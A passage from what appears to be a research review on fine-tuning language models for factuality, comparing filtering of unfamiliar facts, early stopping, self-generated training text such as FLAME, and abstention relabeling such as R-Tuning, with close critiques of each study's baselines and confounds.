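Dang and colleagues then measured how much the model attended to the person's name as it began to produce the fact. The more unknown people the training set contained, the less the model attended to the name and the lower its accuracy. They suggest that the model comes to rely on the wording of the question instead, so errors spread to other questions with similar wording. This would explain the errors on unrelated names, and it resembles the earlier finding that training on poorly stored facts can teach a model to ignore the name. But the evidence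 is correlational, since they did not test whether directly restoring attention to the name would also restore accuracy.

Their experiments are also relevant to how well an imperfect filter works. They replaced between 5% and 100% of the known examples for one attribute with unknown ones, and either kept or deleted the remaining known examples. With the same number of unknown examples, the models always did worse when the remaining known ones were deleted. In the published version, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the degree of unfamiliarity within one type of knowledge matters more than the overall proportion of new facts. A filter that removes 95% of the unknown examples might therefore still leave a serious problem if the remaining 5% are all of one type and the dataset has no known examples of that type.

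The order of the examples can also affect how much a model forgets, even when the data and the number of epochs are the same. In the 2025 version, Dang and colleagues trained first on unknown facts and then on a small amount of known data. When the known data made up 20% of the set and covered every attribute, accuracy came very close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Randomly shuffling the same examples gave a much worse result.

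### Filtering single claims in long answers

Unlike a one-word answer, a long answer usually mixes claims the model knows with claims it doesn't. UNIT-cut, the filtering counterpart of UNIT, removes only the uncertain claims. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, measure this uncertainty from the base model's probabilities. For each token in a claim, they take the alternatives that are likely under the base model and use a second model to identify which would preserve the meaning and which would contradict it. The token's score is the total probability of the alternatives that preserve the meaning, divided by the total probability of both groups. The claim's uncertainty is one minus the product of its tokens' scores.

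Wu and colleagues label the most uncertain quarter of claims in the dataset as unfamiliar. Another language model rewrites each answer without those claims, or writes an apology if no claims are left. The cutoff is relative, so the method removes a quarter of the claims whether the base model knows most of the dataset or very little of it.

UNIT-cut increased the share of correct claims in all 16 combinations of model and training data, both on biographies and on WildHalu, a benchmark of real-world entities, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. The models were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, trained for three epochs. With the full LFRQA dataset of long answers to specialist questions, the share of correct claims in biographies rose from 50% to 71% for Llama and from 50% to 54% for the larger Qwen model. The answers often became less informative, particularly Llama's. When a judge model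 compared Llama's biographies with a reference model's, Llama's won 15.6% of the time before filtering and 10.0% after it, counting ties as half a win.

The experiments include no control that removes a random quarter of the claims. Random removal would also shorten the training answers, and shorter answers alone might make the model write less and leave out the obscure details it tends to get wrong. The rewriting itself could also have an effect.

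Becker and colleagues provide some evidence on this question, because they applied UNIT-cut in their own setup and counted the claims. With Qwen3-4B, it raised the share of supported claims in biographies from 36.0% to 45.1%. The number of supported claims hardly changed, from 5,061 to 5,043, and neither did the number of refusals, from 4 to 3. These figures imply that unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 6,100. If the model had only learned to write shorter answers, dropping claims at random, it would also have lost about a fifth of its supported claims.

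So the model got better at choosing what to leave out, and the gain here doesn't come from abstention. Training on answers shortened at random might also teach a model to keep to the main facts, so we don't yet know whether this improvement requires removing *unknown* claims from the training data. Becker and colleagues test this more directly by varying only the share of known claims, and their result belongs with the evidence on relabeling.

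NOVA, a method that selects whole examples, shows how easily an effect of dataset size can be mistaken for an effect of familiarity. In *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) have the base model write several responses to each instruction. They score familiarity by how consistent the responses are with one another and how many mean the same as the dataset's answer. They then average each example's familiarity rank with its rank from a separate model of answer quality, and train on the top 5, 10 or 15%. They added the quality model because selecting by familiarity alone reduced hallucination but made the trained model worse at following instructions.

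On biographies, training on all 52,002 examples of the instruction dataset Alpaca gave a FActScore of 42.4, and training on the 5% that NOVA ranked highest gave 50.3. Si and colleagues also tested three selection methods that don't use familiarity. At the same 5%, these scored between 47.9 and 48.2, so a small dataset chosen for other reasons produced about 70% of the gain. None of the models abstained, so refusals can't explain the gain. One possible reason is that training on 5% of the data takes a twentieth as many steps per epoch, which leaves less time to learn unknown facts. A random 5% would be a useful baseline.

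Familiarity may still account for the remaining 2 points, and it looks more important on LongFact, a benchmark of long answers on many subjects. Training on the 5% of the data that NOVA selected scored 87.6 there, against 83.1 for the full dataset and 84.9 for the best of the other three methods. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity, because NOVA also used its own quality model.

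### Early stopping as a rival to filtering

If unknown examples do most of their damage late in training, stopping at the right time might make filtering unnecessary. The three studies of short answers allow a rough comparison. In each row, the gain is accuracy after training on known facts minus accuracy after training on data that includes unknown ones.

| Comparison | Gain in a short run | Gain in a long run |
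|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues: MaybeKnown only, against the natural mix | 0.1 points (early stopping) | 1.4 points (50 epochs) |
| Kaplan and colleagues: HighlyKnown only, against half HighlyKnown and half Unknown | about 3 points (best epoch) | 18 points (end of training) |
| Dang and colleagues: known birth years, against unknown birth years | 35 points (1 epoch) | 31.5 points (20 epochs) |

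The first two rows support early stopping, although the second row's best epoch was chosen using the held-out questions themselves, which makes early stopping look slightly better than it is. The third row seriously challenges it. After one epoch, when training could hardly have stopped sooner, accuracy on known birth years was 54.8% for the model trained on known people and only 19.8% for the one trained on unknown people.

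The concentration of unknown facts in one question type probably contributes, but it can't be the whole explanation, because PaLM 2-S trained entirely on Unknown examples still answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown questions correctly at early stopping. A more likely reason is that Dang and colleagues' model had learned about its "known" people from a few dozen rephrased biographies, shortly before fine-tuning. Such facts may be easier to lose than those from ordinary pretraining, as MaybeKnown facts were in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments. Early stopping may therefore protect well-established knowledge but not facts the model has only recently or barely learned.

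Choosing when to stop training is another difficulty with realistic instruction data. Kaplan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 Alpaca examples for five epochs and tracked its accuracy on 229 held-out facts that the base model knew well. Under ordinary SFT, accuracy rose from 82.1% before training to 86.9% after the third epoch, then fell to 80.3% and finally 79.5%. Self-distillation ended at 85.2% and attention-only training at 86.0%. Neither ever matched the peak accuracy of ordinary SFT, though the differences were only a few questions.

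A developer who had stopped after the third epoch would have needed neither method. But the researchers chose the fourth epoch based on how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to the dataset's, as a developer of a chat model might. Most of the damage had happened by then. At that epoch, the judge preferred ordinary SFT's answers 50.5% of the time, self-distillation's 52.3% and attention-only training's 47.2%. Gekhman and colleagues anticipated this kind of problem when they warned that early stopping may work less well on a mixture of tasks with different best stopping points. The Alpaca experiment has no filtered arm, so it doesn't show how much filtering would have added.

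Wu and colleagues present their results as evidence that unfamiliar knowledge does harm even in short runs, in contrast to Gekhman and colleagues. But they trained for a fixed three epochs and didn't look for the epoch with the best factual accuracy. Three epochs may be early for one dataset and late for another. The number of epochs also isn't a good measure of the length of training. When Dang and colleagues taught their model the unknown birth years through further pretraining, accuracy on known birth years fell to 56.0% with a batch size of 16 and to 1.9% with a batch size of 1, which requires many more updates for the same data. They concluded that the number of updates probably determined how severe the drop was.

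This makes the effect of an unreported filter hard to separate from that of an unreported stopping rule. Suppose researchers train a new method on filtered data and its baseline on raw data, both for 20 epochs. Training that long does little harm to a model trained on known facts but may do a great deal of harm to the baseline. If each run had stopped at its best epoch, the filter might have made almost no difference. Disclosing the filter alone doesn't solve the problem, because in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment the same filter makes a difference of 3 points or 18, depending on when the baseline stops.

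## Does text written by the model help because the model knows its content?

Researchers train models on self-generated text to get the benefit of filtering without testing whether the model knows each fact. If a model mostly writes what it knows, a self-generated dataset is in effect filtered, and a baseline trained on gold answers has the same disadvantage as one trained on unfiltered data.

### Two gaps in the assumption

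The two gaps that Becker and colleagues identify, inventions and false beliefs, cause different problems for training. PaLM 2-S was guessing about Benedict, since its answer changed with the prompt. Training on "Louisiana" rewards a guess, as training on "Hubbard County" would, but "Louisiana" is also wrong.

Qwen3-4B-Base seems to have learned the wrong figure for how much of the matter in the universe is dark. It gave 27% in all ten of its answers to questions about this. The right figure is about 85%, while 27% is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. Training on 27% wouldn't encourage guessing, because the model would only be repeating a figure it had learned, but the training could entrench the error.

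Replacing gold answers with the model's own removes unfamiliar claims from the training data, but it can also remove claims the model knows, because the model may not write them when it answers the prompt itself.

### FLAME and its baselines

FLAME is the best-known version of this idea. In a small initial experiment, Lin and colleagues gave Llama-2 7B, a base model from Meta, five sample biographies and had it write ten biographies of each of 495 people. They also had it write ten per person with retrieved Wikipedia passages in the prompt. They then trained the model on each set separately and tested it on 183 other people.

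| Llama-2 7B | FActScore | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Untrained, with retrieved passages | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on its unaided biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on its biographies written with passages | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, its more accurate biographies preferred to its less accurate ones | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
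| DPO, biographies written with passages preferred to unaided ones | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The biographies written with the passages were much more accurate, yet SFT on them produced the less accurate model. This is a cleaner test than comparing gold with generated text, because the same model wrote both sets after being given the same kind of examples. But the two SFT models differ by only 2.2 points, and neither was more accurate than the untrained model. The 18-point difference between the DPO models is harder to interpret because more than the source of the text changed. One model was trained on pairs chosen for accuracy, and the other on pairs chosen by whether the text was written with the passages.

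For general instructions, Lin and colleagues trained the model on its own answers only when a prompt needed factual knowledge. They took 3,200 prompts with human answers from Open Assistant, a crowdsourced set of conversations, and a model classified 1,013 of them as needing factual knowledge. For each of these, they gave Llama-2 70B five similar prompts with their human answers and had it write ten answers. The other prompts kept their human answers. The main baseline was the same model trained on human answers to all the prompts.

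| SFT answers for Llama-2 70B | FActScore, biographies | FActScore, Alpaca Fact | FActScore, FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 44.7 | 38.6 | 54.4 |
| The model's own, for every prompt | 48.5 | 42.0 | 53.3 |
| The model's own, for factual prompts only (FLAME) | 49.5 | 41.4 | 54.2 |

FLAME gained 4.8 points on biographies, 2.8 on Alpaca Fact (241 factual prompts on mixed subjects) and none on FAVA (141 prompts of the same kind). The full method then adds a DPO stage with an additional reward for factuality. It scored 47.9 on biographies, against 42.3 for standard SFT and DPO. Changing only the SFT stage raised the score from 42.3 to 46.3, so most of the full method's 5.6-point gain came from the self-generated answers.

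Shorter answers explain at most part of the SFT gain. The FLAME model wrote about 39 claims per biography and the baseline about 48. Randomly cutting the baseline's biographies to 39 claims would have removed about 3.7 correct claims and 4.8 wrong ones. The FLAME model instead wrote 1.2 fewer correct claims and 7.3 fewer wrong ones, so it mostly left out wrong claims.

The two runs also differ in how often they repeat each answer. Lin and colleagues report 500 SFT steps with 32 examples each, so the baseline, with one human answer per prompt, would have trained on each answer about three to five times. FLAME's data had ten answers for every factual prompt, so the model would have trained on a typical one about once or not at all. Unknown facts do more damage the more often a model trains on them, so any in the human answers would have had more chances to harm the baseline.

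Before any fine-tuning, Llama-2 70B scored 53.1 on biographies when prompted with five examples. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that none of the fine-tuned versions matched this score. Training on the model's own text seems to have reduced the harm from fine-tuning without making the model more factual than it was originally.

### Generated text with and without a filter

FLAME trains on whatever the model writes. Testing whether the model's authorship is enough to improve factuality requires filtered generated text, unfiltered generated text, and gold text of the same length. Newman and colleagues trained models on all three in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025).

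They started from three models that already follow instructions: Mistral-7B-Instruct, Gemma 7B and Llama-2 7B Chat. The tasks were to write biographies, summarize the plots of books and films, and explain medical terms. Gold texts came from Wikipedia, and each model wrote ten texts of its own per subject. A language model split the texts into single claims, a filter chose which claims to keep, and another model, Llama 3 8B, merged those into a paragraph. If no claims survived, the training answer became a refusal. They compared three filters:

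- The document filter keeps a claim if an automatic checker finds support for it in the Wikipedia text. Gold text passes by assumption.
- The probe filter uses the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while processing a claim. A probe is a small classifier, here a logistic regression, that predicts from these numbers whether the claim is true. Newman and colleagues trained the probes on separate subjects, with labels from the document checker.
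- The random filter keeps claims without regard to whether they are true or familiar.

The probe filter rejects more claims than the document filter, so its training texts would normally be shorter. To prevent this, Newman and colleagues counted how many claims each filter would keep in the gold and generated versions of each text, then cut every version to the smallest of the four counts. Gold texts kept their first few claims, and the random filter kept the same number as the others.

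The table gives the average percentage of claims in the trained models' answers that Wikipedia supports.

| Task and model | Untrained | Gold | Gold, probe filter | Generated, random filter | Generated, document filter | Generated, probe filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, Mistral | 29.6 | 54.9 | 66.9 | 53.4 | 69.5 | 76.6 |
| Biographies, Gemma | 25.5 | 36.2 | 42.6 | 43.3 | 57.8 | 62.1 |
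| Biographies, Llama-2 | 31.6 | 32.9 | (no claims left) | 42.2 | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| Plots, Mistral | 13.6 | 34.4 | 64.8 | 52.1 | 67.5 | 70.9 |
| Plots, Gemma | 28.7 | 21.4 | 36.9 | 34.5 | 50.9 | 52.3 |
| Plots, Llama-2 | 47.4 | 25.8 | 37.3 | 50.5 | 59.1 | 59.2 |
| Medical, Mistral | 34.6 | 56.8 | 64.1 | 41.1 | 60.9 | 68.8 |
| Medical, Gemma | 43.6 | 44.1 | 54.8 | 47.9 | 54.6 | 60.7 |
| Medical, Llama-2 | 33.2 | 48.9 | 54.7 | 41.2 | 57.9 | 65.1 |

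Newman and colleagues report that generated text beats gold text by 4 to 33 points. That generated text had also passed the document filter, so the figures combine the effect of who wrote the text with the effect of removing claims. The random filter separates the two. With it, generated text did better than gold in six of the nine cases and worse in three, with differences from +24.7 points (plots, Llama-2) to −15.7 (medical terms, Mistral) and an average of +5.6. Replacing the random filter with the document filter then helped in every case, by 6.7 to 19.8 points (14.7 on average), so most of the dependable gain came from the filter.

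The random-filter result is still surprising, because the training text must have been mostly false. Only about 30% of the claims in Mistral's biographies had support before training, and random selection wouldn't change that share much. Yet the model trained on this text was almost as accurate as the one trained on Wikipedia. The truth of training claims seems to matter less than one would expect.

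A true claim that the model wrote without help is probably one it knows, so checking the model's own text for truth is also a rough test of its knowledge. This would explain why the document filter helps. The probe filter lets more false claims through, and about 14% of the claims it kept in Mistral's biographies lacked support. Even so, the model trained with it was 7 points more accurate than the one trained with the document filter. The probe filter's advantage was generally largest for subjects that appear rarely in a public web corpus, which Newman and colleagues used as a stand-in for the unavailable pretraining data. Both results fit the view that a model's familiarity with a claim matters more than whether the claim is true.

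Another possible explanation is that the probe tends to accept vague claims, which are easier to get right. For example, only the probe accepted the claim about George Washington that "He was taught the classics," while only the document filter accepted the claim that he was born at Popes Creek Landing. Two annotators rated the detail in 100 biographies from the Mistral model trained with the probe filter. Both found at least some detail in 71 of them and plenty in 37. One of the lowest-rated biographies read, in full, "Kurt Eberhard came to prominence."

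### Abstentions, length and repetition

Newman and colleagues do not say how they score abstentions, but they must have excluded them from the average. On plot summaries, Mistral trained with the random filter abstained 66.5% of the time and scored 52.1. The score would be at least 66.5 if abstentions counted as fully supported, and at most 33.5 if they counted as unsupported. A model therefore gets no direct credit for abstaining, but it can still raise its score by abstaining on difficult subjects.

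Some rows of the table are therefore more trustworthy than others. In Mistral's biographies, all the training sets produced abstention rates between 27% and 32% and answers of 10 to 13 claims, so coverage was nearly equal. In its plot summaries, the model trained on gold text abstained 29.5% of the time, less than half as often as the random-filter model. The random-filter model's 17.7-point lead there may only reflect the prompts it declined.

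About half of Mistral's improvement over the untrained model did not depend on choosing the right claims. The share of supported claims in its biographies rose from 29.6% to 53.4% with the random filter and to 76.6% with the probe filter. Before training, Mistral wrote 63 claims per biography and almost never abstained. After training on short texts and refusals, it wrote about 12 and abstained on 28% of people.

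Training on another task had a similar effect. Mistral trained on its own probe-filtered explanations of medical terms reached 56.8% on biographies, a gain of 27 points. It abstained on only 3% of the biographies and wrote about nine claims in each. Explaining medical terms can't have taught it much about people, so nearly all of the gain must come from writing shorter or more cautious answers.

The "gold" baseline in this experiment isn't raw gold data either, because the filters determined how many claims each text kept. The lengths and refusals of the gold texts therefore seem to depend on what the model knew. This helps isolate the effect of the choice of claims, but a developer who fine-tunes on complete Wikipedia introductions would get a different baseline.

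The table favors self-generation more clearly when the probe filters both kinds of text. Generated text then beat gold text in all eight available cases, by 4.7 to 21.9 points. The model's authorship could matter once a filter has removed its worst fabrications, or the probe may work less well on gold text. For Llama-2, the probe rejected every claim in the gold biographies.

The training schedule also put gold text at a disadvantage. Newman and colleagues had one gold text and ten generated texts per subject, and they trained for ten times as many steps on the gold data. The models therefore saw each gold text far more often than each generated text. If the gold texts contained unknown facts, the models had many more chances to learn them, and Gekhman and colleagues found that the damage occurs when models learn such facts. A run with ten paraphrases of each gold text would remove this difference.

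Repetition may also have contributed to the results for short answers. On TriviaQA, Mistral answered 68.3% of questions correctly before training and 44.2% after training on gold answers. After training on its own answers with the document filter, it abstained on 19% of questions and answered 72.9% of the rest correctly, which is only 59% of all questions. Self-generation avoided most of the damage here without adding to the model's knowledge. The probe filter, which did best on long answers, did slightly worse than the document filter on these short ones.

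### Four methods as one algorithm

Newman and colleagues trained on one task at a time, whereas Becker and colleagues compared self-generation with filtering on general instructions, using Qwen3-4B-Base and 3,468 Open Assistant prompts. They describe all four methods they tested as one algorithm with interchangeable parts. For each prompt, the algorithm decides whether to change the answer, picks a source text, splits it into claims and removes those it classifies as unknown. A second model then rewrites what remains. FLAME stops after picking the source text.

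| Method | Prompts affected | Source text | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Those that need factual knowledge | The base model's answer | None |
| UNIT-cut | All | The gold answer | Those about which the base model is uncertain |
| Evidence Rewrite | Those that need factual knowledge | The base model's answer, after a second request for more detail | Those that Wikipedia does not support |
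| Recall Rewrite | All | The gold answer | Those the base model does not consistently recall |

On this view, the methods differ in how they approximate what the base model knows. FLAME counts everything the model writes as known. Evidence Rewrite adds a truth check, so it is close to Newman and colleagues' document filter. UNIT-cut and Recall Rewrite keep the human answer and look for the parts the model knows.

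Recall Rewrite has the most direct test, with five questions about each claim and two answers to each. Becker and colleagues require support on at least two questions because a single question can give the answer away. They allow contradictions on up to two questions because a vague question can have several correct answers.

This test revealed the dark-matter belief. A human had answered the prompt "what is dark matter" with a short definition and the statement that it makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten answers from the base model gave 27%, so the answers to all five questions contradicted the claim. The rewritten answer keeps the definition and drops the percentage. Recall Rewrite removed a true statement, as intended, because the model would have had to learn it during fine-tuning. FLAME might instead have trained the model on the 27% figure.

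The test also makes mistakes. One gold answer gave 1596 as the year Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth. The base model gave the right year in nine of ten answers but named the wrong city in three, each to a different question, so the claim failed. Of the 8,199 claims that Recall Rewrite removed, 19% had no contradicting answer, and some of those were probably known.

The results give no support to self-generation without a filter:

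| Answers used to train Qwen3-4B-Base | Biographies: claims supported | Biographies: number supported | WildHalu: claims supported | WildHalu: number supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold (standard SFT) | 36.0% | 5,061 | 76.6% | 8,059 |
| FLAME | 34.0% | 5,066 | 73.0% | 7,882 |
| UNIT-cut | 45.1% | 5,043 | 81.2% | 8,111 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 42.3% | 3,663 | 80.1% | 7,842 |
| Recall Rewrite | 56.2% | 2,561 | 84.2% | 6,157 |

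The percentages exclude refusals, which were rare except with Recall Rewrite. FLAME did slightly worse than ordinary SFT on both benchmarks. Evidence Rewrite beat FLAME by 8 points on biographies and 7 on WildHalu. Part of the biography gain depended on the request for more detail. Without that step, the supported share was only 37.8% on biographies, though it stayed at 79.2% on WildHalu.

UNIT-cut and Recall Rewrite did even better, and both start from human answers, so a model can benefit from familiar content without writing its own training text. However, Recall Rewrite's lead comes with many refusals, and Becker and colleagues describe it as more conservative responding, not better accuracy at equal coverage.

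### What could reconcile the studies

The studies' results are more consistent than their headline claims. Training on unfiltered text from the model itself gave mixed results for Newman and colleagues, no gain for Becker and colleagues, and a gain on two of three benchmarks for Lin and colleagues. Adding a truth check improved the results in every comparison that included one. It is unclear why FLAME helped Llama-2 70B but not Qwen3-4B.

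Model size is a plausible reason. A 70-billion-parameter model probably knows more of what it writes than one with 4 billion, so its answers should contain fewer made-up facts. The pilot is consistent with this, since Llama-2 7B became slightly less accurate after SFT on its own biographies. But no one has run FLAME on several sizes of the same model family. Becker and colleagues tested it only on Qwen3-4B. On their second base model, OLMo 3 7B, they compared only standard SFT and Recall Rewrite.

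The two FLAME runs also differed in sampling and training. Lin and colleagues sampled ten answers per factual prompt and used a learning rate of 0.000001. Becker and colleagues appear to have used one answer per prompt, and they trained for five epochs with a learning rate ten times as high. The runs had similar numbers of steps, roughly 540 and 500. More repetition and larger updates give a model more chance to learn its own false claims.

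Differences in the prompts seem less important, since both studies used similar subsets of Open Assistant. Both also showed the base model about five similar prompts with human answers before it wrote its own responses. If those human answers are full of names and dates, a model that imitates their level of detail may fill in names and dates it doesn't know. A larger model could match that detail with fewer errors.

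Newman and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, which need no such examples. Gold text often did badly in their experiments, and the extra training on it is a more likely reason than the choice of models, which probably reduced the harm from unfamiliar gold text. *From Parameters to Prompts* (2025) compares training on known and unknown facts for base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The gap in accuracy between training on known and unknown facts widened with longer training, but it was consistently smaller in the instruction-tuned versions.

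### Familiar facts or familiar text

Self-generated text differs from gold text in length as well as in facts. *InstructReplay* (2026) reports that training three instruction-tuned models on 9,600 short factual answers shortened their median response to instruction-following prompts from 190 words to 20, and their solutions to math problems from 242 words to 42. Across 60 fine-tuned models, those whose answers shrank the most tended to lose the most accuracy on general benchmarks. Replacing short gold answers with a model's own longer ones could prevent this even if both contained the same facts. When the task calls for long answers, length can instead bias the comparison in favor of a model that writes less, since it has fewer opportunities to be wrong.

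The model also already assigns high probability to its own text, so training on it changes the network less. Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, which *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes mainly to the use of on-policy data, meaning text that the model being trained has just written. Self-generated answers could therefore protect a model's existing knowledge even if they contained no facts.

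*CroCo* (2026), on preference training across languages, also suggests that a model's own text has advantages apart from the facts in it, though the experiment did not concern factuality. EuroLLM-9B did better than its comparison models in 10 of 14 settings after training on preferences between its own answers. When the answers came from another model and everything else stayed the same, it gained at most 1.7 points over the baseline and often nothing.

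Self-generated datasets are not always close to the model in this sense. *Towards On-Policy SFT* (2026) finds that data aligned with a model's own distribution reduces forgetting, but that self-distilled text is not necessarily aligned with it. FLAME's answers could have this problem, because a model with five human answers in its prompt will write differently from one without them. Recall Rewrite's answers are even further from the model's distribution, because a different model, GPT-5-mini, writes the final version.

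Perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability, would directly measure closeness. But it is a poor substitute for a test of knowledge, because a model can assign high probability to fluent, false text. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that generated texts with low perplexity often have low FActScores, and vice versa. The models trained with privacy protection often wrote text that had lower perplexity than the unprotected model's but was less factual.

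Perplexity can still affect how well training works. In *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination* (2026), a study of errors about cause and effect, rewriting the reasoning in the training data to suit a small model helped only when it did not raise perplexity. The initial rewriting prompt raised perplexity for medium-length reasoning, and errors declined after a revised prompt lowered it. Research on factual hallucination needs a similar intervention that changes perplexity while holding the claims constant.

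The self-distillation experiment by Kaplan and colleagues comes closest so far to answering this question. The model trained on unfamiliar gold facts, so staying close to the model's own outputs can prevent much of the forgetting even when the content is unfamiliar, though it may not stop a model from guessing.

Filtered gold answers state facts the model knows in someone else's words. They helped Qwen3-4B more than its own unfiltered text did. When Becker and colleagues varied only the share of known claims in the answers, a larger share also led to higher accuracy, though with more refusals. Newman and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write the final version of both the gold and the generated texts, which removed some of the difference in wording. The choice of claims still made a large difference, so familiar wording can't be the whole explanation.

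The existing experiments cover all four combinations, but only roughly and with different models:

| | Mostly familiar facts | Many unfamiliar facts |
|---|---|---|
| Text close to the model's own | Its own answers after a truth check | Its own answers written with retrieved passages |
| Text from elsewhere | Gold answers after filtering | Raw gold answers |

In the FLAME pilot, training on less familiar facts lowered the score by 2.2 points when the same model wrote the text. This probably underestimates the effect, because the biographies the model wrote unaided contained many invented claims. A proper test would train the same model separately on each of the four kinds of answers, keep the prompts and the numbers of claims, refusals and repetitions the same, and measure the perplexity of each set before training. Comparing the columns would then show the effect of familiar facts, and comparing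 the rows would show the effect of familiar text.

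## Does relabeling teach a model its limits or only make it abstain more?

Relabeling is meant to teach a model when to abstain. A relabeled model nearly always gives fewer wrong answers, but so would a model that abstained at random. Testing whether the relabeled model has learned anything about its limits requires checking which questions it declines and what it would have answered.

### *R-Tuning* and its baselines

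Zhang and colleagues tested *R-Tuning* on three base models, OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B. The main version keeps every gold answer in the training data and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure". At test time, the model answers first and then states its certainty. The confidence score combines the probability of the answer with the probability of "sure".

If the base model missed a question, a variant called R-Tuning-R replaces the gold answer with one of 16 expressions such as "It is impossible to know." The resulting model either answers or abstains.

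The tests were ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Each covered some topics that appeared in training and some that didn't. The main baseline was Vanilla, the model after plain SFT.

Average precision is calculated over all of a model's answers, ranked by confidence, so abstaining more can't raise it by itself. The main version of *R-Tuning* scored higher than Vanilla in 10 of 12 comparisons, but its median lead was less than a point. With LLaMA-13B on familiar ParaRel topics, for example, it scored 94.4 and Vanilla scored 94.0. When Zhang and colleagues trained on five datasets at once, *R-Tuning* scored higher in 12 of 18 comparisons and lower in 6, with differences ranging from 16 points higher to 10 points lower.

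In three of the 12 single-dataset comparisons, *R-Tuning* led by 10 points or more, always with LLaMA-13B. Part of each lead came from how the researchers measured Vanilla's confidence. They also tried sampling ten answers from Vanilla and using the share that agreed, which cut the three leads to between 7 and 10 points. (In most of the other comparisons this estimator did worse than Vanilla's own answer probabilities.)

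The gap is much larger in accuracy on answered questions. On familiar ParaRel topics, R-Tuning-R with LLaMA-13B got 87.1% of its answers right, against 66.5% for Vanilla, which answered everything. The two measures come from different versions of the method, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that, at least on these topics, the model already had most of the information about which of its answers were reliable after plain SFT, and that relabeling mainly trained it to use that information to decide when to abstain.

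Multiplying R-Tuning-R's accuracy by its answer rate gives the outcomes as shares of all questions, here for LLaMA-13B:

| Test | Correct: Vanilla | Correct: R-Tuning-R | Wrong: Vanilla | Wrong: R-Tuning-R | Declined by R-Tuning-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, familiar topics | 66.5% | 38.3% | 33.5% | 5.7% | 56.0% |
| ParaRel, new topics | 41.8% | 23.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 69.8% |
| MMLU, familiar topics | 43.0% | 24.4% | 57.0% | 18.1% | 57.5% |
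| MMLU, new topics | 51.2% | 32.5% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 51.7% |

R-Tuning-R tended to decline the questions that the untrained model could not answer. On familiar ParaRel topics, the untrained LLaMA-13B could answer 78.5% of the questions that R-Tuning-R answered. Its overall accuracy was 41.5%, which implies that it could answer only about 12% of the questions R-Tuning-R declined. On familiar MMLU topics, the corresponding figures are 56% and 31%. This selection fails when a model has little relevant knowledge. On familiar MMLU topics, the untrained OpenLLaMA-3B scored below the 25% expected from guessing. After training on relabeled data, the model declined 94% of those questions, and the untrained model did no better on the rest.

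But R-Tuning-R also declined many questions that plain SFT (Vanilla) answered correctly. On familiar ParaRel topics, R-Tuning-R answered 44% of questions, while Vanilla got 66.5% right. Even if Vanilla was right on every question R-Tuning-R answered, it must also have been right on at least 40% of the questions R-Tuning-R declined.

The labels probably cause much of this. They record whether the base model answered correctly in a single attempt before any fine-tuning, and a base model can fail because it hasn't learned the format of the task. Plain SFT raised LLaMA-13B's accuracy on these questions from 41.5% to 66.5%, so the base model missed at least a quarter of the questions but could answer them after ordinary training. The *R-Tuning* rule counts such questions as unknown. On familiar topics, the base LLaMA-13B also missed about 59% of the questions on both tests, which is close to the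 share the relabeled model declined.

Zhang and colleagues also report that *R-Tuning* declined between 87% and 99% of questions with no answer, such as one about the lifespan of an invented animal, while Vanilla declined between 1% and 35%. These test sets contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%.

### Random labels as a control

An early version of the random control that *R-Tuning* lacks comes from Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They proposed that a model can't learn a separate answer for each unfamiliar example, so it learns one "blind guess" that keeps the loss low across all of them:

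P<sub>unf</sub> = the distribution P that minimizes the sum of L(P, s<sub>i</sub>) over the unfamiliar examples i

Here s<sub>i</sub> is the target for example i and L is the loss. Under the usual SFT loss, the best prediction that ignores the question is the distribution of targets among the unfamiliar examples. The model then defaults to this prediction when a test question is unfamiliar.

In an experiment with Llama-2 7B on MMLU, one model was trained on data in which the correct letters for unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In a second model's training data, half of those letters were B and half were C. Both models favored the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread and the second's approached half B and half C.

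Kang and colleagues tested relabeling on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. They measured how familiar each question was to the base model by sampling 12 answers from it and counting the wrong ones. They trained one model on gold answers only, a second with "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar questions, and a third with the same number of "I don't know" answers assigned without regard to familiarity. The second model abstained more often as questions became less familiar, while the third abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

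This is the most direct evidence that relabeling can teach a model more than a habit of abstaining. Both models were trained on the same number of abstentions, so their different behavior must come from which examples had them. The result also suggests that the model already has a signal for what is familiar before relabeling, and that relabeling attaches a different answer to that signal.

Unfamiliar examples can have the same effect on a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on texts by GPT-3.5, some of which contained true claims that Llama-2 7B couldn't judge, and it learned to give unfamiliar claims high scores. They trained another on Llama-2 7B's own texts, in which unfamiliar subjects mostly came with errors and low scores. With the same reinforcement learning method, switching to the second reward model raised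 the share of true facts from 53% to 64% in biographies and from 54% to 80% in plot summaries, while the number of true facts stayed about the same. A paper that named only its reinforcement learning method would omit this difference in data.

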